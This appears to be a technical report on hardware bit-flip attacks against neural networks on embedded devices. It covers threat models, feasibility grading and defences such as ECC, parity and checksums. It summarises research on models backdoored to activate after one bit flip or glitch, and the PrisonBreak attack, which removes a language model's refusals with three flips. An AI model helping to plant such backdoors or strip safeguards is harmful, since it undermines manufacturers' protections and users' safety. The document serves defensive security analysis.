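In their own experiments on a Cortex-M4, Hommes and colleagues combined glitches with a backdoor. The attacker first plants the backdoor, for example by tampering with the network before the manufacturer installs it. An electromagnetic pulse or voltage glitch then triggers the backdoor by producing a particular pattern in the network's intermediate values. The attacker does not need to change any stored bit on the device, but must be able to influence the network before installation and access the chip afterwards.

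### Interference on shared FPGAs

An FPGA can hold circuits from several users at once, and these circuits share a power supply even if they exchange no data. When one circuit switches many elements at once, the voltage can dip across the chip and slow neighbouring circuits. An attacker can cause this voltage glitch remotely, using only software.

The voltage dip has to be fairly deep. Gaine and colleagues cite a study by Salami and colleagues in which an FPGA's supply voltage had to fall by at least 25% before a network lost accuracy. Salami and colleagues lowered the voltage steadily, so a short dip may have a different effect. Abumandour and colleagues cite an attack in which one user of a shared FPGA caused faults in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer cannot reach. FPGAs are shared mainly in cloud computing. An FPGA in a car or camera usually runs circuits from one manufacturer, so an attacker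 would first have to get a hostile circuit onto the chip.

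## What the attacker must know and be able to reach

Most published bit-flip attacks assume that the attacker can already run a program on the victim's machine. Others assume an attacker who has physical access to the device, who tampered with the network before its release, or who can overwrite the device's memory remotely. Few embedded systems are exposed to all four kinds of attacker.

### A program on the same machine

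Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, describe what they call the conventional threat model. The attacker is a user without administrator rights on the machine that runs the network, and flips bits in its DRAM with Rowhammer. The attacker also knows the network's architecture, weights and training data, needs no equipment beyond the machine, and usually wants to ruin the network's accuracy.

In DeepHammer, Yao and colleagues assume that the operating system is up to date and isolates programs from each other. The attacker can read the weight file but cannot write to it. Read access is enough because Linux keeps one copy of a file for all programs that map it into memory, so a flip in that copy changes the victim's weights.

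Researchers disagree about whether such an attacker would know the weights. Yao and colleagues argue that many services run publicly available networks, and that attackers can recover private weights from leaks such as power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Chen and colleagues reply that in practice only the owner has the trained weights, and that no existing attack recovers them completely. The answer depends on the product, because anyone can download the weights of a public network that a company installs unchanged, but not those of a network it trains on its own data. On the machine that Yao and colleagues describe, the attacker's program can read the weight file, so the attacker would know the weights in either case.

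Some attacks require less prior knowledge. In *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024), the attacker knows nothing at first, infers the architecture from the victim's use of a shared cache, and recovers part of the weights using Rowhammer. CoarseHammer needs only the architecture. Abumandour and colleagues recover it by recording the victim's operations and their durations, then comparing the record with profiles made in advance. FrameFlip, the attack in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, needs neither weights nor architecture, because it flips one bit in a shared math library, which can disrupt every network on the machine that uses the library.

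### Someone who holds the device

An attacker with physical access to the device can use a laser, voltage glitches or electromagnetic pulses, and does not need to run a program on it. According to Hommes and colleagues, the attacker prepares by buying a board with the same chip, consulting the public documentation, and running the network while trying pulses of different strengths, positions and timings. On the real device, the attacker then times the pulse using signals that the chip leaks as it computes. In the researchers' tests, the board sent a signal when the targeted operation started, so they did not demonstrate this last step.

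How much the attacker must know depends on the target. To skip an instruction, the attacker must know the program's timing but hardly any of the weights, whereas choosing which weights to change with a laser requires knowing all of them. The attacker may be able to extract the weights from a purchased unit. The survey by Hommes and colleagues includes two attacks that extracted a network's parameters, one by Hector and colleagues (2024) with a laser on a Cortex-M3 and one by Mun and colleagues (2026) with electromagnetic pulses on an 8-bit chip. An attacker could therefore study one unit in a laboratory and use the results on another that runs the same network.

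Hommes and colleagues consider voltage and electromagnetic fault-injection equipment affordable but see less practical use for lasers. Their attack needs only one successful fault, and the attacker can keep trying until one works. Most of these faults last for a single operation, so they suit an attacker who wants one wrong answer at a chosen moment.

### Someone who tampered with the model before release

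An attacker who controls training can prepare a network so that the attack needs only one bit flip. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) suggest two ways to get such a network into a product. The attacker may work for the company that trains it, or may publish it on a platform such as Hugging Face, where developers download finished models.

The attacker trains two versions of the network together. The released version behaves normally, while the malicious version misclassifies one chosen image, such as a particular stop sign. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

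loss(other images, both versions) + λ₁ × loss(chosen image) + λ₂ × (number of differing bits).

The first term keeps both versions accurate. The second trains the released version to give the chosen image its correct label and the malicious version to give it the false one. The third minimizes the number of bits that differ between the two versions, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The versions differ only in the last-layer weights that lead to the true and the false class. On average, one bit flip turned the released version into the malicious one.

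Dong and colleagues aimed for one flip because DeepHammer can flip only one bit in each 4-kilobyte page. Wang and colleagues describe getting around this limit by repeatedly moving a page between DRAM and disk until it lands on another suitable weak cell, but the effort rises with each additional flip.

Even after an attacker tampers with the network, someone must still reach the device to flip the last bit. Dong and colleagues assume Rowhammer is used for this. A person who controls training could instead plant an ordinary backdoor, which needs no flip. The advantage of requiring a flip is that an inspector who tests the released network finds nothing wrong, because the malicious behaviour does not exist until the bit is flipped.

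The glitch-triggered backdoor of Hommes and colleagues also depends on tampering before release. The attacker can plant it by altering the training data or by editing three layers of the finished network, which requires no training data.

### A remote party

An attacker who can only send inputs to a device over a network cannot use the methods above without first breaking in. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) assumes that the attacker has already broken in and can write to the stored weights, but has no data and cannot run the network even once. The routes it lists to write access include flaws in software or firmware, and rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide from monitoring tools. Another route is a malicious peripheral that reads and writes memory without involving the processor, though somebody has to connect it.

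An attacker with write access could replace the whole network, so the main reason to change only a few bits is to avoid attention. If the break-in only lets the remote attacker run an unprivileged program, they are in the same position as the local user in DeepHammer and may need Rowhammer.

### Published assumptions compared

Two recent attacks target edge devices, which run a network close to where the data are collected instead of in a data centre. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) attack language models on edge devices, which they say usually lack ECC. They try to make the model give wrong answers in fluent language, so that users do not notice the damage. In an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 50 flips cut the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 65.7% to 7.6%, while a rating of how natural the text sounded fell only from 66.0 to 61.1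 out of 100. Gao and colleagues, in their attack on robot models, assume that the robot's computer shares memory with an untrusted program and has no effective ECC.

| Attack | Assumed machine | Weights known? | Data needed | Flips | Test in real memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search, Rakin and colleagues | Not specified | All | Batch of sample inputs | Median of 13 for ResNet-18 | None |
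| DeepHammer, Yao and colleagues | Shared server | All | Batch of test inputs | 2 to 24 | Desktop PC |
| Attack on compiled code, Chen and colleagues | Shared machine | None, only the architecture | None | Average of 1.4 | Desktop PC |
| CoarseHammer, Abumandour and colleagues | Shared server or edge device | None, only the architecture | None | Median of 24 or fewer | Desktop PC |
| SilentStriker, Xu and colleagues | Edge device without ECC | All | Two generated questions | 50 for int8, 100 for 4-bit weights | None |
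| Attack on robots, Gao and colleagues | Robot computer with shared memory | All | Up to six recorded observations | 1 to 5, or 100 to 300 | None |

The flip counts are not directly comparable, because CoarseHammer's count covers successful runs in which every selected bit flips, while Yao and colleagues produced their flips in real DRAM.

The attacks on language models and robots are the most relevant to embedded devices, but the evidence that they could be carried out physically on such devices is weak. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on data-centre graphics processors and cite earlier Rowhammer attacks on mobile platforms. Gao and colleagues state that their larger budgets of 100 to 300 flips are not a claim about what an attacker could deliver.

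### Which attacker fits which device

Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, writes that edge devices operate "without integrity or safety guarantees for stored data" and are therefore vulnerable to attacks like Rowhammer. This claim is too broad, because Rowhammer requires DRAM and some edge devices have none.

A microcontroller with one fixed program runs no other processes, so the local attacker of DeepHammer and CoarseHammer cannot run code on it. But a microcontroller in a lock, a meter or a toy is easy to get hold of, and anyone can buy another one to practise on. The main concerns are therefore the person who holds the device and whoever supplied the network. A remote attacker would need a flaw in the program or in the way the device accepts updates.

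Many cameras and vehicles use Linux boards that have DRAM but run only the manufacturer's software, so an attacker must break in before using Rowhammer. Physical access depends on where the device is. A camera on a public wall is easier to reach than a computer behind a dashboard, although the car's owner can reach both the computer and its power supply.

An edge computer that runs third-party code resembles a small server. Examples include a factory gateway that hosts applications from several suppliers and a roadside computer whose operator rents out capacity. The attacker can be a customer who is allowed to run programs on the machine, which is the access the Rowhammer studies assume. If the network comes from a public platform, the attacker also has its weights.

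### Safety standards and security standards

Vehicle engineers handle random flips and attacks under separate standards. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions, including random hardware failures, but not malicious acts. Engineers estimate how often random failures would make the vehicle dangerous and compare the result with a target, which is below 10 FIT for the most critical functions. A soft error rate can be used directly in this estimate.

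In road vehicles, attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, which addresses cybersecurity in the engineering of electrical and electronic systems (ISO, 2021). Because "attackers don't roll dice, they choose the path with the least effort", as the software company itemis writes in *Attack Feasibility*, engineers who follow the standard rate how much effort an attack takes instead of estimating a failure rate.

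*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes four levels of attack feasibility, from high, for attacks that take little effort, to very low. One way to rate an attack is to score five factors: the time it takes and the expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. This method comes from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, where the total effort is called attack potential.

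Evaluators already apply such ratings to the attacks described here. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), an industry document for testing the security components of chips in connected devices, uses nearly the same five factors. It lists Rowhammer, several kinds of glitch and flash memory probing. The tests concern the chip's security functions, not neural networks, but the physical methods are the same.

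### Two attacks graded

The smartcard industry has a more detailed version of the scale, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators score each attack once for identification, which means developing and demonstrating the attack, and once for exploitation, which means repeating it on another unit. They assume that a different person repeats the attack and has a script with all the details, such as where to aim and when to fire. The two scores add up to the attack potential, and a lower total means an easier attack.

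The table applies this scale to a laser attack on a microcontroller and to CoarseHammer on a shared edge computer. The grades are illustrative estimates that assume the architecture and weights are public. In each cell, the first number is for identification and the second for exploitation.

| Factor | Laser on a microcontroller | Rowhammer on a shared edge computer |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under a month, then under a day | 3 + 3 | 3 + 3 |
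| Expertise: expert, then proficient | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge: public | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Access: fewer than ten units | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment: specialised for the laser, an ordinary PC for Rowhammer | 3 + 4 | 1 + 2 |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

For comparison, Thiebeauld's (2015) scores for extracting a secret encryption key from a secure chip add up to 26. The laser attack would also total 26 if only a few people at the manufacturer knew the weights, because knowledge this closely held adds 6 points. CoarseHammer would stay at 16 as long as the architecture is public. Its time score is the least certain entry, since the published demonstration used a desktop PC. If adapting the attack to an embedded board took more than a month, identification would score 5 points for time instead of 3, raising the total to 18.

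The smartcard scale understates the difference between the laser and Rowhammer attacks because it measures access by the number of units the attacker uses up. The laser attacker must hold each victim's device, open it and keep it under the laser while the network runs, whereas a Rowhammer program can run on many computers at once. ISO/SAE 21434 accounts for this difference through the window of opportunity, and would probably rate the Rowhammer attack as highly feasible and the laser attack as medium or lower.

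The Rowhammer grade applies only if the attacker is already allowed to run a program on the device. ENISA requires evaluators to score the whole attack, so for a board that runs only the manufacturer's software, the grade must also include the effort of breaking in.

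## Whether targeted attacks on embedded systems are very improbable

When introducing their test of multiple bit flips in the quantized U-Net, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues say that targeted attacks on embedded systems "would be very improbable". This is one of two reasons they give for choosing the flips at random to estimate error rates "under regular operating conditions". The other is that manufacturers report upset rates in the tens of FIT per megabit. They cite AMD's figures for the upset rates, but they cite nothing for the claim about attacks and don't argue for it elsewhere in the paper.

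Although the paper calls targeted attacks very improbable, its introduction lists deliberate bit-flip attacks among the dangers to embedded devices and notes that Rowhammer attackers need no access privileges for the data they corrupt. It also warns that in autonomous driving and aerospace the consequences "can be catastrophic", especially if the attack is targeted. These passages do not contradict each other, since an event can be both catastrophic and improbable, but engineers need stronger evidence to dismiss a risk when its consequences could be catastrophic.

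Regular operation excludes attacks by definition, so random flips are the right way to test it, however likely attacks are. The random campaign is therefore justified without the claim that attacks are very improbable. That claim matters when someone uses the results to decide that a network is safe to deploy.

An attacker who can flip a chosen bit needs only one flip to make the quantized U-Net label almost every pixel as one class. One bias in the last layer has a value of 2,355, and flipping any of its bits 17 to 30 makes it large enough to have this effect. Its class is probably "road", since it covers about 45% of the pixels in the fault-free output. At 0.044 upsets a year for the entire network, radiation would hit one of those 14 bits about once in 400 million years.

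### What other authors say

Researchers who study the attacks mostly disagree, but they do not estimate a probability either. *BARE-AI* (2026) counts Rowhammer, glitches and laser pulses among the realistic ways to corrupt a network and calls the result an unacceptable risk in safety-critical uses. Xu and colleagues also treat edge devices as exposed to Rowhammer. Both papers describe what a capable attacker could do, but not how many people would try.

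Hector and colleagues take a middle position. They call attacks on parameters worrying, but in 2022 they described the field as still at an early stage and pointed out that most studies were simulations. Researchers have since carried out complete attacks on desktop computers and used a laser to change chosen weights on a microcontroller, so the criticism is now somewhat weaker.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) comes closest to supporting the claim, in a report on Rowhammer attacks against graphics cards. It suggests that the attacks mainly threaten large AI customers and shared hosting services, where strangers' programs run on the same hardware. It adds that attackers targeting home users have "certainly easier ways to execute arbitrary code on your PC". The article is about PCs, but the same reasoning applies to many embedded devices.

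### Five premises behind the claim

An engineer could defend the claim with five premises: the device runs no untrusted code, the attacker does not know the weights, specific bits are hard to flip, the equipment is expensive, and there are easier ways to do harm.

The premise that the device runs **no untrusted code** holds for nearly all microcontrollers, but on larger devices outside code can get in by routes that are easy to overlook. A car's entertainment system with a browser runs untrusted code whenever somebody opens a web page, and according to Hackaday, researchers had Rowhammer working in a page's JavaScript by 2015. The driver-assistance network usually runs on a separate computer with its own memory, which limits the danger.

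Attackers can also reach devices through app stores. Hackaday reports that the security company McAfee found malicious software in more than 50 apps in Google's official store. The software targeted older Android devices through flaws that manufacturers had fixed between 2016 and 2021. Many embedded products run old software for years, so an engineer cannot assume that a device that was secure when it left the factory will stay secure.

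A remote attacker usually has to break into a device first to run a program on it, but this may not always be necessary. Abumandour and colleagues cite Nethammer, a 2020 attack that causes Rowhammer flips by sending network requests. It works only if the device bypasses its cache while handling the packets, and the sender cannot choose which bits flip, so it is poorly suited to targeted attacks.

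Keeping the weights secret protects well against attacks that search for particular weight bits. Abumandour and colleagues tested B3FA, the attack that recovers part of the weights through Rowhammer, and gave it 90% of the weight bits. In simulated memory with at most 10 weak cells per million, it never reduced a network to chance accuracy, and the flips it placed never lowered accuracy by as much as a tenth of its original value. This was partly because few of the bits it chose lay on weak cells.

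Secrecy does not stop CoarseHammer or the attack on compiled code, because the attacker needs to know only the network's architecture. It also gives little protection if the product uses a modified public network. Abumandour and colleagues describe Invisible Hands, an attack that ranks the weights of a public language model and flips the same bits in a victim model with the same architecture. A private network on a microcontroller is better protected if the chip prevents people from reading its flash memory.

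**Exact bits are hard to flip.** This premise holds completely for Rowhammer attacks on flash and on-chip SRAM. For DRAM, it depends partly on the chip's built-in protection. Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) found in *Phoenix* that DDR5 resists Rowhammer better than DDR4 because its protection has fewer blind spots. An attacker has to track thousands of refresh operations to exploit them.

The researchers nevertheless flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 chips they tested, made between 2021 and 2024, and took full control of a standard desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). Manufacturers cannot update DRAM that is already in use. A car or an industrial controller may run for 15 years, so the bits in its memory must remain hard to flip even with attacks that nobody has invented yet.

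Researchers described Rowhammer in 2014 and have since extended it to phones, DDR4, DDR5 and graphics memory. Amir (2026) notes in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that Nvidia had recommended ECC against attacks on its graphics cards for a year before GPUThor bypassed it. These results do not show that any particular embedded board is vulnerable, but they make it unwise to assume that an attack that fails today will always fail.

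The laser and electromagnetic equipment that Gaine and colleagues used is too expensive for most people. But Rowhammer needs no equipment, and a voltage glitch needs very little. Hobbyists build voltage glitchers for game consoles around microcontroller boards that cost a few dollars. The price of equipment is therefore a good reason to consider precise changes to individual weights on a microcontroller improbable, but a poor reason to dismiss attacks that skip an instruction, which can do as much damage.

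The strongest premise is that attackers have easier ways to do harm. The Android malware that McAfee found downloaded ready-made exploits for the particular device, gained full control through ordinary software flaws and replaced core system libraries, all without bit flips. An attacker with that control could replace the model file or change the program that uses the model's answers. Even Rowhammer attackers often prefer full control to damaging a network directly. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* describes two attacks that use bit flips in a graphics card's memory to take control of the whole computer.

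An attacker can also manipulate what the sensors detect without touching the device. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their target classifier labeled it as a different sign in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The stickers affect every passing car with a similar classifier, but they work only at that spot and anyone can see them.

On a device that is well protected against ordinary tampering, a bit flip may be the easiest attack left. Many products check a digital signature when they start and refuse to load a modified model. This does not detect a bit flip that occurs in DRAM afterwards, unless the software repeats the check.

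| Premise | Microcontroller with one fixed program | Linux board with only the manufacturer's software | Computer that also runs other people's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No untrusted code | Holds | Holds until somebody breaks in | Fails |
| Weights unknown | Holds for a private network if the chip blocks readout | Holds for a private network if the file is encrypted | Fails if the network is public or the file is readable |
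| Exact bits hard to flip | Holds for stored weights, but skipping an instruction is easier | Uncertain, as it depends on the board's DRAM | Fails if the DRAM has enough weak cells |
| Expensive equipment | Fails for voltage glitches | Fails for voltage glitches | Fails, because Rowhammer needs none |
| Easier ways to do harm | Holds unless the device accepts only signed software | Holds unless the device accepts only signed software | Holds unless the system confines the attacker's program |

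A remote attack on the weights stored in a microcontroller can reasonably be called "very improbable". That description is less convincing for a glitch attack by someone with physical access to the device. On a closed Linux board, the claim depends mainly on the last premise, because an attacker who breaks in usually has no need to flip individual bits. On a computer that runs other people's programs, the premises give the claim little support.

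Even where the last premise holds, it makes only bit-flip attacks improbable. If anyone can replace a device's model file, an attacker has little reason to use Rowhammer, but the device is still vulnerable to deliberate attack.

### Objections to treating an attack as an improbable event

Attacks are deliberate, so they have no natural rate that engineers could measure in a neutron beam. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), an essay on security protocols, makes the general point that ordinary engineering guards against bad luck, whereas security engineers have to assume that the worst error will occur at the worst moment, because an opponent chooses both. An attacker may therefore begin with a bit pattern that radiation would produce only once in 400 million years.

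Cox (2008) raised a related problem in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage. Attackers respond to what defenders do, so the probability of an attack is not fixed. The factors also depend on one another, because attackers look for targets that are both weak and valuable.

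A small example shows how much this dependence can matter. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 devices guard something worth a million euros each, and the other 990 guard something worth 1,000 euros each. Attackers ignore the cheap targets and successfully attack each valuable one with a probability of 10% a year. Across all devices, the average attack probability is 0.1% and the average loss per attack would be 10,990 euros. Multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of about 11 euros per device per year. The true figure is

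10 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000 euros,

about 90 times as much. An average attack rate for "embedded systems" has the same weakness, since it mixes doorbells with vehicle computers.

The claim can still be defended on the grounds that engineers have to decide where to focus their effort. "Very improbable" may simply be a judgement that few people have both the means and a reason to attack. That judgement is legitimate if it is made for a specific product and attacker, and revised when either changes. A newly published tool can quickly make an attack much more likely without changing the soft error rate.

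Another objection is that attackers can reuse their work. If a manufacturer installs the same weights in a million devices, one analysis identifies the damaging bits in all of them, so the effort per device may become tiny. However, *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) points out that backdoor attacks designed without regard to a chip's weak cells work on some devices and fail on others, partly because unintended flips interfere.

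But this variation only slows the attacker down. ROBBIN first records which cells flip on the target device, then chooses where in memory to put each part of the network, taking unintended flips into account. On three ordinary DDR4 chips, the backdoor worked close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. Glitches that skip an instruction depend less on individual memory cells, so their timing should carry over more easily between devices of the same model.

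People also attack devices they own. In 2011, hackers published a glitch for the Xbox 360 in which a small added chip sends a brief pulse to the processor's reset line. The pulse makes a security check succeed when it should fail, so the console runs unapproved software. In 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin used voltage glitches to take control of Tesla's entertainment computer and later of its Autopilot computer, which runs the driver-assistance networks.

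These cases show that some people will glitch an embedded device, but not that anyone would glitch a neural network, because both attacks targeted the start-up process. An owner who can run any software has no reason to flip the network's bits. Most owners also don't want their own car to misread the road.

The owner's interests are different if the network exists to restrict the person who holds the device. A driver may want to disable the camera that checks whether they are watching the road, and a thief may want a stolen phone to accept the wrong face. Language models with built-in restrictions are another example. In the PrisonBreak attack, described by Xu and colleagues, three flips reduced the refusal rate of a model with 7 billion parameters by 86%, and the model kept 98% of its accuracy on harmless tasks. The manufacturer of such a product has to treat every customer as a possible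 attacker with unlimited physical access.

### Evidence from devices in use

There appears to be no public record of a bit-flip attack on a neural network in use. The published demonstrations, from DeepHammer to CoarseHammer, took place on researchers' own machines. Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that, after more than a decade of research, nobody has reported any Rowhammer attack in the wild.

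The long absence of reported Rowhammer attacks supports the claim to some extent. Criminals quickly adopt software exploits that work, as the Android malware shows, and they have had plenty of time to adopt Rowhammer. The most likely explanation is that ordinary software flaws are easier to exploit and more reliable.

The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that attacks are improbable when the target is a neural network. Companies have only recently begun to put neural networks into large numbers of products, so there has been less to attack. A successful attack would also be hard to recognise. Reloading the model erases a flip in DRAM, and a glitch during a calculation leaves the stored weights intact. An investigator who did find a flipped bit could easily blame radiation. If the only symptom were a wrong answer, most owners would blame the network, since networks also make mistakes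 when nobody has attacked them.

### How rare attacks must be to matter less than radiation

Although an attack has no natural rate, engineers can calculate how rare attacks would have to be for random flips to remain the larger problem. For the unpruned 8-bit U-Net at 20 FIT per megabit, radiation causes 0.044 upsets a year. If 1% of them do harm, the rate of harmful upsets is

0.044 × 0.01 = 0.00044 a year,

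or one in about 2,300 device-years. Successful attacks must be rarer than that to matter less, assuming that an attack does no more harm than a harmful upset.

The 1% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. If flips do harm mainly in int32 arrays, the share of sensitive bits is roughly the share of bits in those arrays, which is 0.2% to 9.7% for the six vision and speech networks of Abumandour and colleagues. The U-Net's share is much smaller. It has about 2,400 biases outside its deepest layers, and most errors came from flips in the top 15 bits of each bias. That makes about 36,000 sensitive bits among 249 million, or 0.014%.

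| Share of upsets that do harm | Where the share comes from | Device-years per harmful upset | Harmful upsets a year among a million devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | Int32 arrays in DS-CNN | 240 | 4,200 |
| 1% | Assumption | 2,300 | 440 |
| 0.2% | Lowest share of int32 arrays in the six networks | 11,500 | 90 |
| 0.014% | Sensitive bias bits in the U-Net | 160,000 | 6 |

All four rows use the U-Net's size and upset rate. The last row probably underestimates the harm slightly, because it leaves out the scales and the weights of the first layer. Even so, it suggests that 1% is far too high for this network, so attacks would have to be much rarer than one in 2,300 device-years to be the smaller problem.

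A float32 version would have four times as many bits as the 8-bit one. If flipping 1.3% of them would do harm, as Hong and colleagues estimated for VGG16, radiation would cause a harmful upset about once in 440 device-years.

The type of memory matters just as much. At the rate that Matana Luza and colleagues measured in DRAM, the break-even point for a 1% share rises from 2,300 to about 120,000 device-years. On an FPGA, however, upsets in the configuration memory add to the harm from random errors. The estimated 50 FIT for functional errors on the ZU9EG equals one error in about 2,300 device-years, even if flips in the weights do no harm.

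These figures also assume that the device runs continuously. A car that runs for an hour a day is exposed to upsets for only a twenty-fourth of the time, so at 1% it would have a harmful one every 55,000 years. An attacker, however, can choose an hour when the car is running.

The lack of reported attacks cannot settle on which side of the break-even point a product lies. Suppose that N device-years have passed without a reported attack, and that investigators would recognise and report a share d of attacks. If attacks occurred independently at a constant rate, that rate would be below

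3 / (N × d)

with 95% confidence. With 100 million device-years and a recognition rate of one in a thousand, the limit is one attack in about 33,000 device-years. This is rare enough for the 1% assumption but not for the U-Net's 0.014%. Both inputs are guesses, and a lower recognition rate would weaken the limit further.

Severity and timing lower the break-even point. Let u be the upset rate, h the share of upsets that do harm, and k the harm of an average attack divided by the harm of an average harmful upset. The two risks are equal at an attack rate of

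u × h / k.

If an attack does 100 times as much harm as a random error (k = 100), the break-even rate at 1% falls to one in about 230,000 device-years. A large k is plausible for a vehicle because an attacker can choose both the error and the moment, whereas a random flip may spoil the image while the car is parked, or so badly that the software detects it.

Bit-flip attacks give a reason to test and protect the stored weights only if the attacker could not do the same harm another way. If the attacker would replace the model file when bit flips failed, protecting the bits would prevent no harm, so such attacks should not count in this comparison.

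Attacks can also hit many devices at once. Even after a decade without attacks, if a malicious program reached 1,000 devices in a fleet of a million and flipped bits in each, it would do more damage in an afternoon than radiation would do to the whole fleet in two years at a 1% share.

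## Which protections work against random flips, and which against an attacker

Error-correcting memory would repair nearly every random flip in the U-Net's weights, but an attacker who can flip three chosen bits in one word of that memory can get past it. Most protections have a similar weakness because they handle the errors that usually occur by chance, and an attacker can cause different ones. A few low-overhead measures help against both.

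### Error-correcting memory and scrubbing

Abumandour explains that DDR4 memory with ECC stores 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, so it needs an eighth more memory. The usual code corrects one flipped bit in each 64-bit word and detects two. Abumandour considers such chips too expensive for low-cost edge devices.

Two random flips seldom land in the same word. If a memory of W words suffers n upsets, the expected number of words with two flips is about

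n² / (2W).

The unpruned 8-bit U-Net fills 3.9 million words. At 20 FIT per megabit, it would average 0.44 upsets in ten years, and the chance of two in the same word is about 1 in 40 million.

Some systems also scrub their memory by regularly reading every word and writing back the corrected version, so that single flips do not accumulate. At ground level this adds little protection. If upsets were a thousand times as frequent, the chance of a double error would rise a millionfold to about 1 in 40, but daily scrubbing would reduce it to about 1 in 150,000. One particle can flip several neighbouring cells, so manufacturers often assign neighbouring cells to different words.

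An attacker can aim for several flips in one word. Two flips stop the program or raise an alarm, but three often look like a single error, so the memory "corrects" a fourth bit that was right. Rowhammer can cause all three flips within one refresh interval, so scrubbing comes too late to correct them one at a time. Abumandour describes an attack in which the attacker first finds single flips by the delay that each correction causes, then adds more flips in the same row.

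How much ECC hinders Rowhammer depends on the number of weak cells. If weak cells occur independently, 1 GiB of data at the DDR4 median of 33 weak cells per million would contain about 370 words with two weak cells and an average of 0.3 words with three. On the worst of the 40 modules that Abumandour and colleagues cite, which had 2,065 per million, more than 60,000 words would have at least three. ECC is therefore a serious obstacle on typical memory but a small one on the worst, and GPUThor has bypassed it on a graphics card. ECC doesn't protect against a glitch that skips an instruction, because the stored bits are still correct.

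### Check bits and limits inside the parameters

A network can often spare a few of its own bits for error checking. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe MATE, which replaces unimportant fraction bits of the weights with an error-correcting code. Another method sets the lowest bit of each weight so that all weights have the same parity (an odd or even number of 1s). If a weight's parity is later wrong, the device treats that weight as zero. Neither method needs extra memory, but both add time to each run.

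Parity detects any single flip in a weight but not two flips in the same weight. An attacker can evade this check by flipping both the top and bottom bits of an int8 weight, which changes it by 127 or 129 steps instead of the 128 from flipping the top bit alone. The attack then needs twice as many flips to do about the same damage, and placing two flips in one byte is hard with Rowhammer.

In the quantized U-Net, the upper 15 or 16 bits of a typical int32 bias only repeat the sign, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues suggest using them to detect or correct errors. A device could take a majority vote among them. In the last-layer bias of 2,355, bits 17 to 31 should all be 0, so a vote would undo the single flip that makes the network predict one class everywhere. An attacker would have to flip eight of those 15 bits, or flip a lower bit, which does less harm. A few layers contain very negative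 biases that need all the bits, but ReLU usually sets those channels to zero anyway.

For float32 networks, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues propose a change to the parameters that needs no extra memory or computing time. Their tool finds exponents in which one flip would set all eight bits, or the lower seven, to 1. It then raises or lowers the exponent by one so that at least two of its bits are 0. If the fraction stays the same, 1.5 becomes 0.75, and 0.1 becomes 0.05 or 0.2. Flipping bit 30 of 0.75 gives about 2.6 × 10³⁸, whereas flipping it in 1.5 gives NaN. No single flip in the lower exponent bits can raise 0.05 above 1.

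Depending on the setting, the tool changes between 2,433 and 40,754 of the unpruned network's 31.14 million parameters. The two mildest settings hardly affect normal operation, with scores for recognising road of 97.84 and 97.85, compared with 97.84 before the change.

The gain in robustness is limited because flipping bit 30, the most damaging position, still produces an enormous number, which may overflow to infinity in a γ value. An attacker can choose to flip bit 30 of a positive weight. The method also doesn't help int8 networks, whose values have no exponents.

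Abumandour protects against flips in bit 30 by checking the range of each parameter. The method stores the smallest and largest parameter of a float32 model and resets bit 30 of any parameter outside that range. In a network that detects faulty machines by their sound, the share of parameters in which one flip could halve the accuracy fell from 30.61% to 0.33%. Across six networks, the check increased the running time by an average of 2.46%.

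A knowledgeable attacker would look for flips that keep values within the range. In DS-CNN, the small speech network, 7.94% of parameters still had a bit that could cut accuracy by a tenth. That is a small share for radiation to hit by chance, but an attacker could choose from about 2,000 such parameters.

### Checksums and keyed codes

A checksum is a short number that a device calculates from the stored weights and compares with a saved value. A common 32-bit version, CRC-32, detects every one- or two-bit error in a file the size of the quantized U-Net and misses about one in 4.3 billion larger random errors. It takes up four bytes, and each check requires reading the weights once.

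There are about 2.6 × 10²⁴ ways to flip three of the network's 249 million bits, and roughly 600 trillion of them leave the checksum unchanged. CRC-32 is public, so an attacker can search these for a harmful combination. If the attacker has write access, it is easier to change the weights at will and save a new checksum.

Shorter checksums are even weaker. RADAR, a defence against bit-flip attacks, keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) cite a detection rate of 96.1% on ResNet-18, with 5.6 kilobytes of extra memory and less than 1% extra computation. They note that an attacker who can also reach the checksum needs only one more fault to avoid detection, so RADAR relies on secure memory inside the chip.

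A message authentication code protects against an attacker because its calculation includes a secret key. Without the key, an attacker cannot tell which changes to the weights would pass the check, and cannot compute a new code for altered weights. A 128-bit code occupies 16 bytes, and many microcontrollers have circuits that speed up the calculation. The device must keep the key where the attacker cannot read it. A digital signature takes longer to verify, but the device needs only a public key, so it has no secret to protect.

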